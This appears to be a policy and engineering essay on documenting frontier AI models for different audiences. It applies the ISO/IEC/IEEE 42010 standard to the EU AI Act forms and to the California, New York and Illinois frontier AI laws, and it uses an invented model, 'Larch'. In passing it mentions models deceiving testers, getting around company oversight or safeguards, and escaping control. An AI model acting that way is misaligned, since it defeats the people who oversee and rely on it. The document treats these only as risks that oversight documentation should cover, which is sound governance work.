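- Evidence required: The scoring rules, the settings, the number of attempts and a sample of the tasks. A list of every planned test, marked as completed, abandoned or unreported. Results on matched tasks with and without clues that reveal a test.
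- Conventions for reading results: Averages include every attempt, and the best attempt appears separately. Each result carries a label stating whether anyone can repeat the test, only people with special access can, or nobody outside the company can. The author marks tasks that might have been in the training data.
- Not suited to: Choosing a product, deciding who is legally responsible for harm, or publishing methods that would help attackers.

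The conventions for reading results may be the most valuable part. Suppose Larch completes 90% of 400 tasks before an update and 89% afterwards. The standard error of the first figure is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 400, or 1.5 percentage points. This gives a 95% margin of about three points either way, so the drop could easily be chance. Without a stated margin, a deployer might delay an update for no reason, or a developer might advertise a one-point rise as an improvement.

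The conventions also cover the content filter, because two correct documents could appear to disagree if they reported results with different filter settings. If Larch gave harmful answers in 20% of attacks with the filter off and in 1% with it on, an author could use both figures in the weapons misuse view, but only the 1% figure in the reliability view.

These specifications are too short to conform to the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft, which also requires items such as aspects and the relations among view components. Longer versions would still let a developer set an easy check for success or hire unskilled attackers. The draft recommends giving a rationale for each viewpoint, which would make poor choices easier to criticize.

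Someone other than the developer could also write the viewpoints. The 2022 edition allows a claim of conformance for a viewpoint separately from any description. An independent body could therefore publish a weapons misuse viewpoint and ask several developers to apply it, which would make their results easier to compare.

### Whether a trained model has an architecture

One might object that 42010 is the wrong kind of standard for a trained model. Programmers decide how to divide a program into parts. A model's developer chooses its training data and the arrangement of its layers, but nobody designs most of what the model learns. Machine-learning engineers call the arrangement of layers the "architecture", and two models with the same architecture can behave very differently after different training. The properties that matter most to a regulator are behaviours that the developer discovers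 by testing the model. On this argument, a collection of test results is a laboratory report, and calling it an architecture description adds nothing.

Larsen and Moghaddam give the objection some support. They point out that the popular documentation templates arc42 and C4 assume components with predictable behaviour and stable interfaces. An AI component gives probabilistic outputs, and its behaviour can change when the data changes, even if nobody has edited the code.

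The system around a model does have a designed structure, which partly answers the objection. In *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4*, Rausch and Wittek drew the structure of three industrial systems. One generates tests for an old program. An AI agent writes the test code, the system runs it, and the agent uses the error report to correct the code until the test succeeds. The diagrams show the agents, their tasks and tools, the files they exchange and the checks on their work. They can also show which version of a language model drives the agents, but the model itself remains a labelled box. Rausch and Wittek report their own experience from joint projects with companies and did not measure whether readers understood the diagrams better than other documentation. Their work shows that an AI product can be described this way, but it doesn't settle the objection about the model inside.

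An architecture description can cover a model's learned abilities even though they have no blueprint. The standard's definition of architecture includes an entity's fundamental concepts "or properties", and according to the ISO/IEC/IEEE 2022 text, an architecture can pertain to behaviour as well as structure. Architecture descriptions are also suitable for natural systems, such as wetlands, which have no human designer.

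According to the draft's annex, the committee worded the definition to accommodate both people who regard architecture as a conception in someone's mind and people who regard it as a property of the thing itself. The annex also mentions using a simulation to describe the statistical properties of a process, so a view can include statistical evidence. For a frontier model, an author could treat a tendency to deceive testers as a fundamental property and include test results in the view that describes it.

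This reply is a sound reading of the standard, but if any important property can be part of an architecture, the word "architecture" no longer helps an author decide what to include. The standard has no test for what is "fundamental", so the choice again depends on which concerns the author considers relevant.

Structure and measured behaviour also differ in how well they support prediction. An engineer who knows the dimensions and materials of a bridge can calculate how it will carry a load that nobody has tried. Four hundred test results give much weaker grounds for predicting how a model will respond to a new kind of request. Even a good viewpoint can only document this limit.

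An architecture description can still specify what a system must do when a model's behaviour becomes unreliable. In an example from Larsen and Moghaddam, if three or more of a model's inputs shift by over two standard deviations for more than 12 hours, the components that depend on the model must switch to a fallback within two hours. Engineers can include this rule in the system's design and test whether the system follows it without having to explain why the model behaves as it does.

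### Frameworks for machine learning

Some researchers have proposed viewpoints for the parts of an AI system that older frameworks omit. Muccini and Vaidhyanathan developed their proposal in *Software Architecture for ML-based Systems* after working on the queues at the Uffizi Gallery in Florence, where their team built a ticketing system that used machine learning and cut waits from hours to minutes. The framework they had covered the software, the connected devices and the physical space, but it had no viewpoint for machine learning.

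One brief proposal includes a learning viewpoint and a data viewpoint. The learning viewpoint would cover the machine-learning components and the flow of work between them, and the data viewpoint would cover the data and the pipeline that processes it. Data scientists and ethics experts could both use the learning view, so the proposal relates one view to several groups.

The museum project suggests that such a viewpoint should also frame the question of what change in the world would make a model's past results irrelevant. The team had trained the system on two years of data, and it ran for more than 20 months with an error rate of 0.02 until the pandemic closed the museum in February 2020. When museums began to reopen, the researchers no longer knew how many visitors would come or how long they would stay, and concluded that they probably couldn't trust the old data or the model. Muccini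 and Vaidhyanathan present the two viewpoints as a direction for research, and did not write or test the specifications.

Naming viewpoints is much easier than specifying them. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, Goujon declares four, covering the concepts, the layers of implementation, governance and ethics, and adoption in regulated settings. Goujon describes the model as partially conforming to 42010, a status the standard does not recognize. The formal specifications of the viewpoints and the record of unaddressed concerns do not exist yet.

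Heyn and colleagues went further towards a working framework, arranging views in a grid with a column for each "cluster of concern" and a row for each level of detail. The clusters include the AI model, the data strategy, the learning process, the context of use, safety and ethics. The four rows run from a general analysis, through the overall concept and the detailed design, to monitoring while the system runs. Project teams choose their own models and diagrams.

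They developed the grid in VEDLIoT, an EU research project on using deep learning in connected devices. Sixteen people from companies and universities took part in fortnightly meetings to adapt the framework to the project's needs. They then applied it to an automatic emergency brake for cars. The learning view in the top row required the system to distinguish between a pedestrian in the car's lane, a pedestrian elsewhere on the road and an empty road. Further down, the context view specified that people must be at least one metre tall for the system to detect them, a limit that depended on where the camera was mounted. The data view required training images with random faulty pixels, to prepare the system for an ageing camera.

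This example shows that an architecture description can include a trained component without explaining its weights. The description covers what the component had to learn, from which data, under which conditions and with what monitoring. A frontier developer could write similar views of its training process and safeguards.

Heyn and colleagues also interviewed four developers, one from each of the project's use cases, which included a smart mirror and a fault detector for high-voltage switches. All four found it helpful to treat qualities such as safety explicitly, and two thought the framework made design decisions easier to trace. One developer had trouble deciding where to start, and another wanted more views of the software and explicit treatment of certification.

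The evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers took part in the meetings and influenced the result, and only four of the 16 participants worked in industry as developers of deep-learning systems. The interviewees compared the framework with their companies' usual methods from memory, and no team built the same system without the framework as a comparison. Heyn and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selection bias and call for further validation.

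The products were also much narrower than a frontier model. The designers of an emergency brake can specify the road, the camera and the smallest person it must detect. A general-purpose model may draft a contract for one customer and operate a computer for another, so its developer would struggle to fill in the context-of-use column.

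## Rules that give regulators, deployers and the public different documents

A frontier developer writing its own viewpoints could start from what lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have already decided different readers should learn about a model. These lawmakers mostly divide documentation by audience, which 42010 permits but does not require.

### What applies in December 2026

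The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document them since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission may evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

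Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. AGORA's archive entry, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), dates that chapter to 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Developers that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

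California's frontier model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, although large developers have been able to register since 10 November.

### One form with three columns

The Code's Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which a developer can fill in to show that it has recorded what the Act requires. Each entry has three boxes beside it, one for each intended reader: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI, and "downstream providers". The EU uses this last term for deployers who build the model into their own AI systems, not for companies that only give their staff a chatbot.

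IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* reproduces the full form, which has 45 entries, counting each row of boxes separately. About 35 are for the AI Office, 33 for national authorities and 23 for downstream providers. All three groups get 14 entries, including the model's name, release date, intended uses and types of training data. Another 15 are for the AI Office and national authorities but not downstream providers. A few, such as the hardware and software needed to run the model, are only for downstream providers.

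A developer gives downstream providers their entries without waiting for a request, but gives authorities theirs only when the AI Office asks. A deployer could therefore have all 23 of its entries before any regulator has seen one. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what the authority strictly needs at the time.

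Some of the intended readers may not be ready either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese article on the start of enforcement, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact for market surveillance by March 2026. The deadline was August 2025.

For four quantities, the form sets a different level of precision for each audience.

| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
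|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters in the model | At least two significant figures, such as 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | One of eight ranges, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training, testing and validation data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Length of training | Days elapsed and days of hardware use | One of four ranges, such as three to six months | Nothing |
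| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | Order of magnitude, such as 10²⁵ | Nothing |

The coarser figures protect commercial secrets but give the reader less information. The top range for parameters is "more than one trillion", so models with two trillion and ten trillion parameters would have the same entry. The form also doesn't specify whether a developer should record 8 × 10²⁵ operations as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, so two honest developers could round differently. Anyone who has both the exact and the approximate figure can still check whether they agree.

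The restrictions are not entirely consistent. National authorities get only the order of magnitude of the computation used in training, but they get the energy used to two significant figures. An engineer who knew roughly how efficient the hardware was could use the energy figure to estimate the computation more closely.

One clear advantage of the form is that the developer records each fact once and the boxes determine who gets it. This resembles the "projective" approach in the 42010 draft. The form also has a date and a version number. The developer must update it when the model changes and keep the old versions for ten years after release.

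It is weaker on concerns. Each entry gives a topic and a suggested length, such as 200 words for "Decision rationale", but not the question the reader is trying to settle. A developer could write 200 accurate words about why it chose a particular training method without mentioning that a safer method had been available. The omission would be obvious if the entry were worded as "Which alternatives did you reject, and what would they have changed?"

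The form does better on conventions for reading answers, at least numerical ones. The developer must explain how it measured or estimated computation and energy, and must define the units it uses to count data, such as words, images or hours of video. These explanations serve the same purpose as a legend in 42010. The form sets no such conventions for written answers beyond suggested lengths.

### What deployers are not given

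Downstream providers learn the broad sources of the training data, such as web crawling or user data, and get a general description of how the developer cleaned and processed it. They do not get the entries on how the developer obtained and selected the data, on the subjects, places and languages it covers, or on measures to detect bias and unsuitable material such as illegal content.

Suppose a company wants to use Larch, the invented model from the previous section, in software that sorts job applications. It would learn that Larch's training data included text from the web and from users. The two authorities, but not the company, could find out whether most of that text came from one country and whether the developer had looked for prejudice against any group.

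The box for downstream providers is also empty for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This omission is more surprising, because a deployer that downloads a model could use the hash to check its copy.

The form has no entry for test results, so no audience can get them from it. It therefore doesn't answer a deployer's most practical questions, such as how often the model fails and whether it indicates when it has failed. It also doesn't show whether the model is biased in practice, since the entry on bias covers only what the developer did with the data.

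Deployers can ask for more information. Measure 1.2 of the chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, requires a developer to provide additional information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own obligations under the Act. The developer normally has 14 days to answer. The job-application company could argue that it needs to know about bias for both reasons.

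This right is limited because the developer may protect its trade secrets and the deployer has to know enough to ask. The second ground for a request may also be weak for now because, according to 高, the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027. If the developer refuses, the deployer can complain through a new channel about the developer's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity.

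In 42010's terms, the form covers concerns that somebody attributed to deployers in advance. Deployers can correct that list by exercising their right to ask for more information, but each answer helps only the deployer who asked unless the developer adds it to the form. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information, in whole or in part, but doesn't require them to.

### The EU model report and its public summary

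The form contains very little about danger. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a large-scale risk linked to the most advanced capabilities. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts such a model on the market. Unlike the form, this report goes to the regulator without a request, and it is unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

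The report must justify the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe because it cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help, and state that a successful unaided attack in testing would undermine the argument, so the AI Office would know to watch for one.

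Most of the remaining contents concern evidence. The developer provides all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explains how testers ran and scored each evaluation and tried to draw out the model's full abilities. It also describes the limits of its safeguards and its uncertainties about how people will use the model. Much of the evidence that the weapons misuse viewpoint requires for Larch would belong in this report.

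The developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. Five samples may reveal a scoring method that is wrong most of the time, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare error. If graders wrongly marked 2% of answers as harmless, five random samples would have a 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, chance of including at least one of them. With 100 samples, the chance would be about 87%. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and the low chance of finding rare errors with five is a good reason to do so.

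In the report, the developer supplies any available reports from independent evaluators, without having to endorse them, and explains whether and how the evaluators influenced the decision to release the model. This would reveal some disagreements, but the Code doesn't require the developer to list where its conclusions differ from the evaluators'.

Developers update the report when something undermines their justification, such as a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities. For their most capable models, they normally do so at least every six months. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Because the changelog covers only this report, it would not show that the latest version contradicts something the developer told its customers.

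The same chapter requires the developer to publish a summary of the model report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs to give only a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It may omit the summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

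The Code doesn't require the developer to mark what it has removed. If the summary doesn't mention deception, a reader can't tell whether the developer didn't test for it, tested and found nothing, or found something and removed it. A short note marking each removal would distinguish the last case from the others without revealing the details.

Deployers do not get their own version, but they have their entries from the form, the public summary if there is one, and the right to ask for more. A deployer that needs to know how reliably Larch resists manipulation would have to ask for results that the AI Office already has.

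The word "model" may cause confusion between these documents. According to the chapter's glossary, it generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including those with few or no safeguards. But where the Code compares one model with another, the word refers to a single version. A customer reading the form is probably thinking of the version on sale, so the form and the model report could have different entities of interest.

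### California's public and confidential documents

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its fullest requirements are for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which is a safety framework for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model.

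The transparency report begins with basic facts such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, so most companies would not need a new document.

The framework and the report resemble a viewpoint and a view. In the framework, the developer defines the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and describes how it tests for them. In the report, it applies these conventions to one model. The law therefore lets readers take each commitment in the framework and look for the matching result in the report. The EU form lacks this link. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

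But the developer writes both documents, so two companies may set different thresholds and publish reports that nobody can compare directly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument for leaving the tests to developers at first, but a weaker one against a common format for the results, which could stay the same while the tests changed.

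Unlike the EU form, California also defines the main concern, which is catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

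This definition is precise but narrow. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, none of the incidents would meet the threshold. The EU's categories are much broader and include risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A developer might therefore report a low catastrophic risk in California and a substantial systemic risk in the EU for the same model. A journalist comparing the two statements would need both definitions to see that both statements could be true.

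A large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It sends them every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, through a portal linked from the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see them.

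The public therefore learns how the company says it manages internal risks, because the framework has to cover them, but not what the company found. The gap is greatest for a model that the company uses but has not released. Under SB 53, a developer need not publish a transparency report until it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company could use an unreleased model for much of its research, and only the Office of Emergency Services would see its findings on those risks from outside the company.

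When a developer publishes its framework or transparency report, it may redact text to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those interests allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is better than the EU arrangement for public summaries, because readers at least know that something is missing and why. A regulator or court could later compare the published document with the unredacted version.

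SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have followed their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Critics have already alleged breaches of the law.

The ban has no equivalent in 42010. Its wording isn't limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so it could also apply to claims in a sales brochure or investor presentation. If so, a developer would have a legal reason to make consistent claims to different audiences. But the law doesn't require anyone to compare the statements, and two claims could conflict even if the developer had reasonable grounds for each.

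### New York's version, and Illinois

The RAISE Act copies most of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in the two states as identical. The texts differ slightly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer could probably satisfy both states with one framework written to New York's wording. The rules on redactions and false statements are also nearly the same.

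New York differs mainly in what the state itself receives. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, lists everyone who owns 5% or more. The developer also sends the office summaries of risk from internal use every three months. It can follow a different schedule only if the office agrees, whereas in California the developer can set the schedule itself.

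New York's office can also extend the list, since it may consider new requirements for reporting or publication. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act therefore gives somebody other than the developer a general way to add concerns that the original authors missed. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, the state announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 and was still hiring for it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

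The RAISE Act also shows how easily links between parts of a document can break. One provision exempts developers' reports on internal-use risk from public disclosure and cites section 1421 for those reports, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. The equivalent exemption in California's law cites the correct section, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty without correcting the reference.

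Incident reports differ much more than the public documents do. Suppose thieves copy Larch's weights but nobody is hurt. A developer that had signed the EU Code would have to tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. California and New York count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might not have to report it to either state. If somebody were hurt, New York would generally expect a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days.

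A report written after three days will contain less than one written after 15. Both states let developers amend their reports, but the EU Code requires a developer to record which relevant information it does not yet have, and to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. This record of missing information resembles the record of known issues that the 42010 draft requires in each view. An official who found a difference between two reports could then see whether missing information caused it.

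On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). New York's proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would also require independent audits, according to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

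In their accounts of the Illinois law, Davis Wright Tremaine regard the three states' laws as substantially harmonized and as a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions partly fit the documentation. The public documents in California and New York are close enough to share, but the confidential ones go to different offices at different times, and nobody has to check them against one another.

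### Standards that sort transparency by audience

Engineers have also tried to specify what different readers need. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems such as robots and self-driving cars, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 separately for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a low level calls for basic information about how the system works. At a higher level, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at the next level they can ask what it would do in a given situation.

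The levels make transparency testable, which 42010 does not do. A buyer could require level 3 for users and level 4 for accident investigators, then check whether the product complied. But a level measures what one group can find out, so a high level for each group would not show that the groups had received compatible answers. The levels also fit language models imperfectly. A chatbot will explain any answer it gives, so it might seem to reach a high level for users, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

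ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that someone might disclose about an AI system. It relates each element to the objectives of different stakeholders but doesn't grade systems. A frontier developer would benefit mainly from the shared vocabulary, because a regulator and a customer who used the same names for the same elements could more easily tell whether two documents covered the same thing.

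Someone writing a 42010 description could start the list of stakeholders with the five groups in IEEE 7001, though these leave out investors and independent researchers. The elements in ISO/IEC 12792 could help the writer decide what a view should contain.

### The rules in 42010's terms

The table below compares the four sets of documents with the main elements of an architecture description. Lawmakers did not set out to follow the standard, so a gap in the table is not a legal defect. The most consistent gap, shown in the last column, is that none of these rules requires a developer to compare what it has told different audiences and list the conflicts. The 2020 draft of 42010 does require an author to record known inconsistencies. The links between documents are strongest where the same audience can read both documents, as with California's framework and transparency report, and weakest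 between public and confidential documents.

| Documents | Named stakeholders | Stated concerns | Reading conventions | Links between documents | Record of inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, but not the public | Topics only, with no questions | Units, precision and methods for numbers; suggested lengths for text | One source for all three readers; names any earlier model on which this one is based | None |
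| EU model report and public summary | AI Office and the public, but not deployers | Whether systemic risks are acceptable, and what would change that | Detailed for the full report; none for the summary | Changelog between versions; may refer to earlier reports; removals from the summary need no label | None |
| California's SB 53 | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risk, precisely but narrowly defined | Legal definitions; the developer sets its own thresholds | Transparency report follows the framework; no required link to the confidential summaries | None, though redactions need a reason and the law bans false statements |
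| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as California's, with power for the office to require more | The same as California's | The same as California's | None, with the same rules on redactions and false statements |

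## Correspondences, inconsistencies and a worked reconciliation

Clause 6.9 of the 2020 ISO/IEC/IEEE draft of 42010 contains the rule on recording known inconsistencies. The clause covers consistency, correspondences and correspondence methods. The published edition has the same three parts, though their wording may differ.

### What clause 6.9 of the draft requires

That rule is the only firm requirement in the part on consistency. Authors are also advised, but not required, to include or cite an analysis of whether the views and other elements are consistent. According to a note, the committee prefers consistent descriptions but accepts that authors may lack the time or information to resolve every conflict, in which case they must record those that remain.

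Under these rules, a developer must record the inconsistencies it knows about but need not look for any. A developer that compared its system card with its customer guide and found five conflicts would have to record all five, while one that never compared them could still conform with nothing to record. Making the analysis compulsory would remove this incentive not to look.

The 2022 ISO/IEC/IEEE draft defines a correspondence as an "identified or named relationship between two or more" elements of a description. An element can be anything the author has identified or named, such as a concern, a view or a table of results. One element might refine another, depend on it or be consistent with it. The draft requires the author to list the correspondences and state which elements each one connects.

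A correspondence method is a rule that a correspondence has to satisfy. For each method the author applies, the description must record either that it holds or all its known violations. The draft's example is a car with six software applications, including braking and GPS, and four electronic control units. A correspondence called "bundledOn" shows which applications run on which units. The method, M1, requires every application to run on at least one unit.

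Mathematically, a correspondence is an n-ary relation, a set of lists with n items each. "bundledOn" has n = 2, so it is a set of pairs, and a pair such as (braking, unit 2) would mean that the braking software runs on the second unit. M1 holds if the set pairs every application with at least one unit.

A frontier model developer could define a correspondence called "supportedBy", which pairs each safety claim in its customer guide with test results in its system card. The method could require at least one result for every claim. If the guide stated that the model refuses to write malware and no test supported this, the developer would have to record a violation.

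A note in the draft puts the burden of proof on the author by treating a method as violated if nobody can show that the correspondence satisfies it, or if the correspondence doesn't exist. But the author chooses the methods, and the draft doesn't require them to be demanding. Another of its examples requires every view to have a version number above 1.5 before publication, and a regulator would learn very little from that.

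Correspondences can also connect more than two elements. The draft's example is a three-way link between part of a system, the requirement it satisfies and the evaluation that shows it does. RM-ODP, an older ISO framework for distributed computing, links views only in pairs. The difference matters for AI documents because three of them can conflict even if each pair is consistent.

### Linking separate documents

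The draft places its rule on inconsistencies under the heading "Consistency within an architecture description". A developer could treat its system card and its regulator filing as separate descriptions and argue that it need not record a conflict between them in either.

Under a note in the 2022 edition, one description can count as an element of another, which suggests a way to close this gap. A developer could write a short index whose elements are the system card, the filing and the customer guide. A conflict between any of these would be an inconsistency within the index, so the draft's rule would apply. The index need not reveal confidential material. For example, readers could learn from the entry "Section 4 of the filing refines section 7 of the system card" that a more detailed account exists without seeing its contents.

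ISO/IEC/IEEE give a different reason for the note, saying that engineers need to relate the descriptions of one architecture when they compare alternatives and make decisions. A frontier developer's documents describe one model for several readers rather than alternative designs, but the same kind of link works for both.

If the filing refines the system card and the system card refines a public summary, then the filing refines the summary. Consistency doesn't carry over in this way, so authors can't infer it from a chain of links. For example, "Larch accepts images" is consistent with both "Larch has 73 billion parameters" and "Larch has 20 billion parameters", but those two statements conflict with each other.

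### One source or several

In the synthetic approach to producing views, the architect uses correspondences to integrate the separate views. The projective approach instead derives every view from one source.

If a developer's safety team writes the system card, its lawyers write the regulator filing and its sales engineers write the customer guide, the company has completed only the first half of the synthetic approach. Until somebody adds the correspondences, readers have to work out whether "the model" in one document is the same thing as "the service" in another.

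The EU's Model Documentation Form is closer to the projective approach. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) presents the form as an easy way to compile the required information. A computer could produce some of the form's entries from others, such as the parameter range from the exact number of parameters. But no routine procedure can turn hundreds of pages of test results into a useful paragraph for customers, because somebody has to decide what customers need to know.

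*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, November 2026) proposes combining the two approaches as "shared evidence with audience-specific views". The developer keeps one versioned store of claims, test results, assumptions and disagreements, and people use it to write separate explanations for engineers, decision-makers and the public. Each explanation identifies what it simplifies and directs readers to the evidence or to an expert. When the evidence changes, people review every explanation that depends on it.

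In one of Zhu and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a new observation about an energy-storage material casts doubt on a claim that several explanations use. The store of claims shows which explanations depend on that claim and who is responsible for each. A scientist then reviews the reasoning, while an operations manager checks whether the safe operating limits need to change. Zhu and colleagues point out that updating the store would not be enough if nobody were assigned these responsibilities. For a frontier model, the equivalent might be discovering a new way around a safeguard. The developer could use the store to see at once that its system card, filing and customer guide all relied on the claim that testers had found no way around it.

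The proposal is plausible but untested. Zhu and colleagues assessed it with two invented cases and acknowledge that judging their own design risks confirmation bias. They also cite existing products, such as one from the customer-service company Intercom that answers both customers and support staff from the same content. These products show that one source can serve different audiences, but not that the explanations stay accurate when the evidence changes.

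They also warn that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation, so adversarial scrutiny may need independent accounts. Using a single source prevents accidental differences between accounts, including those that might have exposed an error in the source. A sensible compromise would be to take numbers, dates and definitions from a shared record, but have separate authors assess the risks independently and then compare their judgements.

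### How requirements engineers manage inconsistency

Long before frontier AI, software engineers faced a similar problem in requirements engineering, which is the work of establishing and recording what a new system must do. Customers, managers and engineers often want different things, so their accounts of the system conflict.

*Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management* (Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, 1996) defines an inconsistency as a relationship that should hold between two parts of a specification but does not. This covers logical contradictions as well as mismatches between, say, a diagram and a paragraph. So nobody can detect an inconsistency until someone has stated the relationship. If a developer never decides that its customer guide should include every limitation in its system card, a limitation missing from the guide breaks no rule. This is a strong argument for writing correspondence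 methods before comparing documents.

The paper's main example is a telephone whose behaviour two analysts describe in separate diagrams. The diagrams could show two parts of one telephone's behaviour or two telephones that interact, and different consistency rules apply in each case. The same distinction applies to documents about AI. If a system card and a customer guide both describe the model alone, their results should match. If the guide describes a product that contains the model, the results may differ, but the two documents should still agree on which model the product contains.

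An inconsistent specification is dangerous because it effectively contains two versions, and a reader may see one without realizing the other exists. A regulator and a deployer who receive different documents about the same model face a similar risk.

Even so, Easterbrook and Nuseibeh oppose enforcing consistency at all times. It is expensive, it delays useful changes, and it can commit people to decisions too early. Building on work by Finkelstein and colleagues, they allow separately owned accounts to conflict, but they keep a record of each known conflict and what anyone has done about it. They describe five possible responses:

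- Ignore the conflict but keep track of it, if it is isolated or the risk doesn't justify the cost of fixing it.
- Delay a decision until more information is available.
- Circumvent the conflict by changing or disabling the rule, for example because the case is a genuine exception.
- Ameliorate it by taking steps that improve the situation without removing the conflict.
- Resolve it immediately.

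The record also includes resolved conflicts, because a later change can undo a resolution. If a developer corrected its customer guide in March, an update in June could bring the error back.

Inconsistencies can also indicate that information is missing. In one example, the requirements for an operating system stated that every command had to finish within two seconds. The designers spent days trying and failing to speed up an operation that needed a lot of disk access. When they went back to the analyst, they learned that users only needed prompt feedback, so a message stating how long the operation would take was enough. Relaxing the limit would have removed the conflict without revealing what users needed.

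In a survey of the field, Robinson and colleagues (2003) similarly observe that inconsistent requirements often reflect conflicting needs among stakeholders, and that developers need to see these conflicts. Citing Finkelstein and colleagues, they describe the conflicts as a starting point for finding useful information that people might otherwise miss.

The evidence for this approach is limited. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh demonstrate it with the telephone example and a prototype tool, but do not compare projects that used it with projects that did not. They also deal with draft specifications, where engineers can leave a conflict because they expect to settle it later. Published AI documents differ because a deployer may rely on a customer guide the day it appears.

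A developer should therefore leave a conflict between published documents unresolved only if it labels the conflict for readers. As a precedent from software engineering, Easterbrook and Nuseibeh describe a 1991 system that attached "pollution markers" to inconsistent data, which warned people about the data and kept it away from sensitive parts of a program.

### Six kinds of difference

Sorting differences by cause is useful because each cause needs a different remedy. The definitions below are easier to apply if readers treat each statement as the set of possibilities it leaves open. For example, "between 50 and 100 billion parameters" leaves open every number in that range, while "73 billion" leaves open only one.

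- **Precision:** One statement is a coarser version of the other, so every possibility in the narrower set A is also in the wider set B. In symbols, A ⊆ B.
- **Configuration tested:** The statements report results from different set-ups, such as a model with and without its content filter.
- **Date:** The statements describe different times or versions.
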